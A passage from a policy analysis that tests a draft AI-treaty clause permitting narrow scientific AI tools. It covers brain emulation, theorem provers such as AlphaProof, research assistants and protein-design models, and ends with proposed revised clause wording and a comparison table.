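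A finished human emulation would fail the breadth test by design, although MIRI's compute limits might not cover it. Engineers who copied the strength of each connection directly from a scan would not be optimising an AI's parameters, so they would have no training run to report under the draft's definition. Inspectors might still notice the chips needed to run the emulation. In a 2008 road map for brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that a fairly simple simulation would take about 10^18 operations a second, which is about what 1,000 H100s can do at full capacity. A more detailed one could take 10,000 times as many.

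The best compromise is probably to permit brain maps, require a licence to simulate a mammal's whole brain, and review findings about how brains learn before publication. The review would slow down ordinary neuroscience, including research on memory loss, and some neuroscientists would surely refuse to cooperate. Human emulation needs its own negotiation, partly because the clause's expiry date would be a strange condition to impose on something that might be a person.

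### Proving theorems

AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, writes proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets an ordinary computer program check every step. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems and, together with a separate geometry system, scored at silver-medal level. Its developers started with a network trained on code and mathematical text, then had it practise on about 80 million problems that a general language model had translated into Lean.

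The clause would not exempt AlphaProof, which writes its proofs in Lean, because Lean is also a programming language. Allowing proofs as an output would not fully solve the problem, because AlphaProof was built from a network that had already learned about code in general. Testers might well get it to write useful programs after a little retraining. A prover trained only on formal mathematics would be easier to permit but probably weaker.

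DeepMind's lawyers would argue that a proof is not a program, and in practice they would usually be right. But a user could ask the system to prove that a faster way to train neural networks exists, then extract the method from the proof. The technical body would have to control which statements users may ask the system to prove. Many questions in pure mathematics would be safe enough, though not questions about the fastest way to multiply matrices.

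A prover would contribute very little directly to human enhancement. It might help alignment researchers more, because they could be certain that a complicated argument had no gaps, though not that it proved the right theorem.

### Reading papers and planning experiments

OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind has been available to selected customers since April 2026. It can review scientific papers, analyse data and use databases to work through multi-step problems. It would clearly not qualify under the clause, because it writes text and code and could do many of the outside tasks. OpenAI reported that it scored 75.1 per cent on a bioinformatics test, only slightly above the 73.2 per cent scored by the company's general model, GPT-5.4, so a drafter would gain little by treating such a product as narrow.

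Refusing this kind of tool could mean losing useful research. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) describes AI agents that designed aptamers, short strands of DNA or RNA that attach to a target, and used laboratory results from each round in the next. Against thrombin, a protein involved in blood clotting, none of their 167 designs worked in the first round. In the second round 54 of 208 worked, and in the third 131 of 311, or 42 per cent. The agents beat predictors that had seen no laboratory results, but that comparison doesn't show how much the agents' general abilities contributed, because a narrow program might also have learned a good deal from the same measurements.

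Disputes are most likely over tools that combine biology with language. Arc Institute's *BioReason-Pro* joins the protein model ESM3 to the general language model Qwen3, and explains in words what a protein probably does. Its makers could remove the explanations and keep a narrow predictor, but biologists would lose a way to judge its predictions. *AMix-2* (2026) would be harder to separate because it represents proteins and ordinary language in the same way inside a single model, so inspectors could not remove its English without retraining it.

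Both would be hard to permit under any version of the clause. A biologist could still use an older chatbot to read papers and pass the useful facts to a narrow tool by hand. This is slower, but the biologist stays in control of what the tools do together.

A literature assistant could help with every route to augmentation, because each depends on findings scattered across thousands of papers. AI research does too, so the assistant could help with it just as easily.

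### What researchers lose without general models

A ban on new general models may set back mathematics more than any other field. At the 2024 Olympiad, people had to translate the problems into Lean for AlphaProof, and AlphaProof took up to three days on some of them. A year later, a version of Gemini, Google DeepMind's general model, reached the gold-medal standard by solving five of the six problems in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. Contest problems have known answers, so this is only indirect evidence about research.

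General models also do well where scientists have little data. Ostarkov and Semakin (2026) compared them with models trained specifically on chemistry in *General-purpose foundation models surpass specialized ones on chemical property prediction tasks*. With only 60 measurements to learn from, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat the specialised models on five tasks. This is a real advantage because an early drug project may have about that much data.

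General models also seem better than specialised ones at interpreting experiments. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), 24 general models answered an average of 37.3 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 25.0 per cent for four models specialised in science. Differences in size or training could explain part of that gap. The specialised models were also derived from chatbots, or at least resembled them, so the result doesn't show how a tool like ESMFold2 would perform.

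Specialised systems still lead in protein design. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reports laboratory results for proteins that the general model GPT-6.2 helped design, with evidence of binding for all five targets. Of 322 designs, 35 (about 11 per cent) bound their target. According to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), 18 of the 35 were for one target and only one was for another.

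GPT-6.2 designed the shapes, and specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which candidates to test, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) explains. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design system, had reported a success rate of 19 per cent, and Biohub's lowest rate for small binders was 36 per cent. These comparisons are rough because the teams mostly chose different targets, with only one shared by Biohub and OpenAI.

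Specialised models also lead in ranking mutations by their effect on a protein. *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* (2026) tests 13 general models on 276 such tasks. The best general model beat most predictors that use only the protein's sequence, but not the leading specialised model. Specialised models are still improving. *A General Harness for Protein Foundation Model Fitness Prediction* (2026) reports that VenusREM2 reached an average correlation of 0.556 with laboratory measurements on a standard collection of tests, 0.038 above the previous best.

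The lead may come partly from the form of the answers. *S1-Omni* (2026) compares a model specialised in science with general models on 66 tasks and argues that many scientific answers must fit a strict format, such as three-dimensional coordinates. A system built to produce coordinates has an advantage over one that must write them as text.

Specialised programs may not keep their lead over general models. On a test listed by oaoage of how well models rank mutations by stability, GPT-6.2 scored 0.57 and the older GPT-5.6 scored 0.41. GPT-6.2 also correctly predicted how small molecules fit into proteins in 93 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for DiffDock-L, a specialised program. Some of these scores may reflect answers the model had memorised, and OpenAI's models are still weak at predicting a whole structure from its sequence.

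The best results may come from using both kinds of system together. In *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* (2026), an AI agent wrote instructions in plain English for a specialised protein generator. The target was GM2A, a protein involved in a rare inherited disease, for which nobody had reported a designed binder. An earlier attempt with 30 designs had failed, but six of the agent's 89 designs bound strongly. The clause would not allow this combination as a new permitted system, although a person could write the instructions instead.

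Permitting only narrow tools would therefore probably set augmentation back less than it first appears. Researchers would keep the best protein-design tools, the polygenic scores and the tracing software. Better general models would help them plan and interpret experiments, but an edited child would still take a couple of decades to grow up, and doctors would still need years to find out whether an implant was safe. Mathematicians would probably lose more, because they could use a better model's proof as soon as they had checked it.

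What people would lose also depends on the rule for older models. If they could keep using every general model that existed when the treaty began, they would keep GPT-6.2 and GPT-6 Astra. With a cut-off in August 2025, they would lose both unless officials found that these models could not substantially help AI research, which seems unlikely.

### Revising the clause

The trials suggest five changes. The clause should allow public weights for tools that are nearly useless as a starting point for general AI, and it should not switch off a patient's implant. It also needs a way to permit the speech decoder's older language model, a limited permission for proofs, and separate rules for brain research. The revised clause would keep the original conditions and add these:

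> 7. A system may also output words that it decodes from a person's brain signals, or proofs of statements in pure mathematics that the technical body has approved and a fixed program can check.
> 8. The compute limit and the breadth test do not apply to a language model that was already public when this treaty took effect, if developers do not change it and it only chooses between words a brain decoder proposes. Connecting the model to the decoder needs no further permission.
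> 9. Developers may publish the weights if testers find that turning the system into a general one would save less than a tenth of the compute needed to train one from scratch. Paragraph 6 then does not require anyone to delete the weights or stop running the system for its declared task.
> 10. When a permission ends, people who depend on a medical implant may keep using it, and its makers may maintain it.
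> 11. Research that maps nerve tissue is not restricted. Simulating the whole brain of a mammal requires a separate licence, however the developers set its parameters. Nobody may publish a learning method found in a brain, or use it in AI, until the technical body has reviewed it.

| Tool | Original clause | Revised clause |
|---|---|---|
| ESMFold2 | Permitted only if Biohub keeps the weights | Permitted with public weights |
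| Herasight's polygenic score | Needs no permission | No change |
| The Davis speech decoder | Refused | Permitted |
| Google's flood-filling networks | Permitted, but officials could restrict the field | Permitted, with separate rules for simulation |
| AlphaProof | Refused | Refused, but a prover trained only on formal mathematics could qualify |
| GPT-Rosalind | Refused | Refused |

The exception for published weights gives up the most control. If someone later finds a way to turn protein models into general ones with little compute, the technical body can stop approving new releases but cannot recall ESMFold2. The permission for proofs would cause more everyday arguments, because mathematicians often discover only afterwards that a result in pure mathematics has a use in computing. The technical body could ask to see proofs before publication, but it would need mathematicians good enough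 to recognise a better training method.
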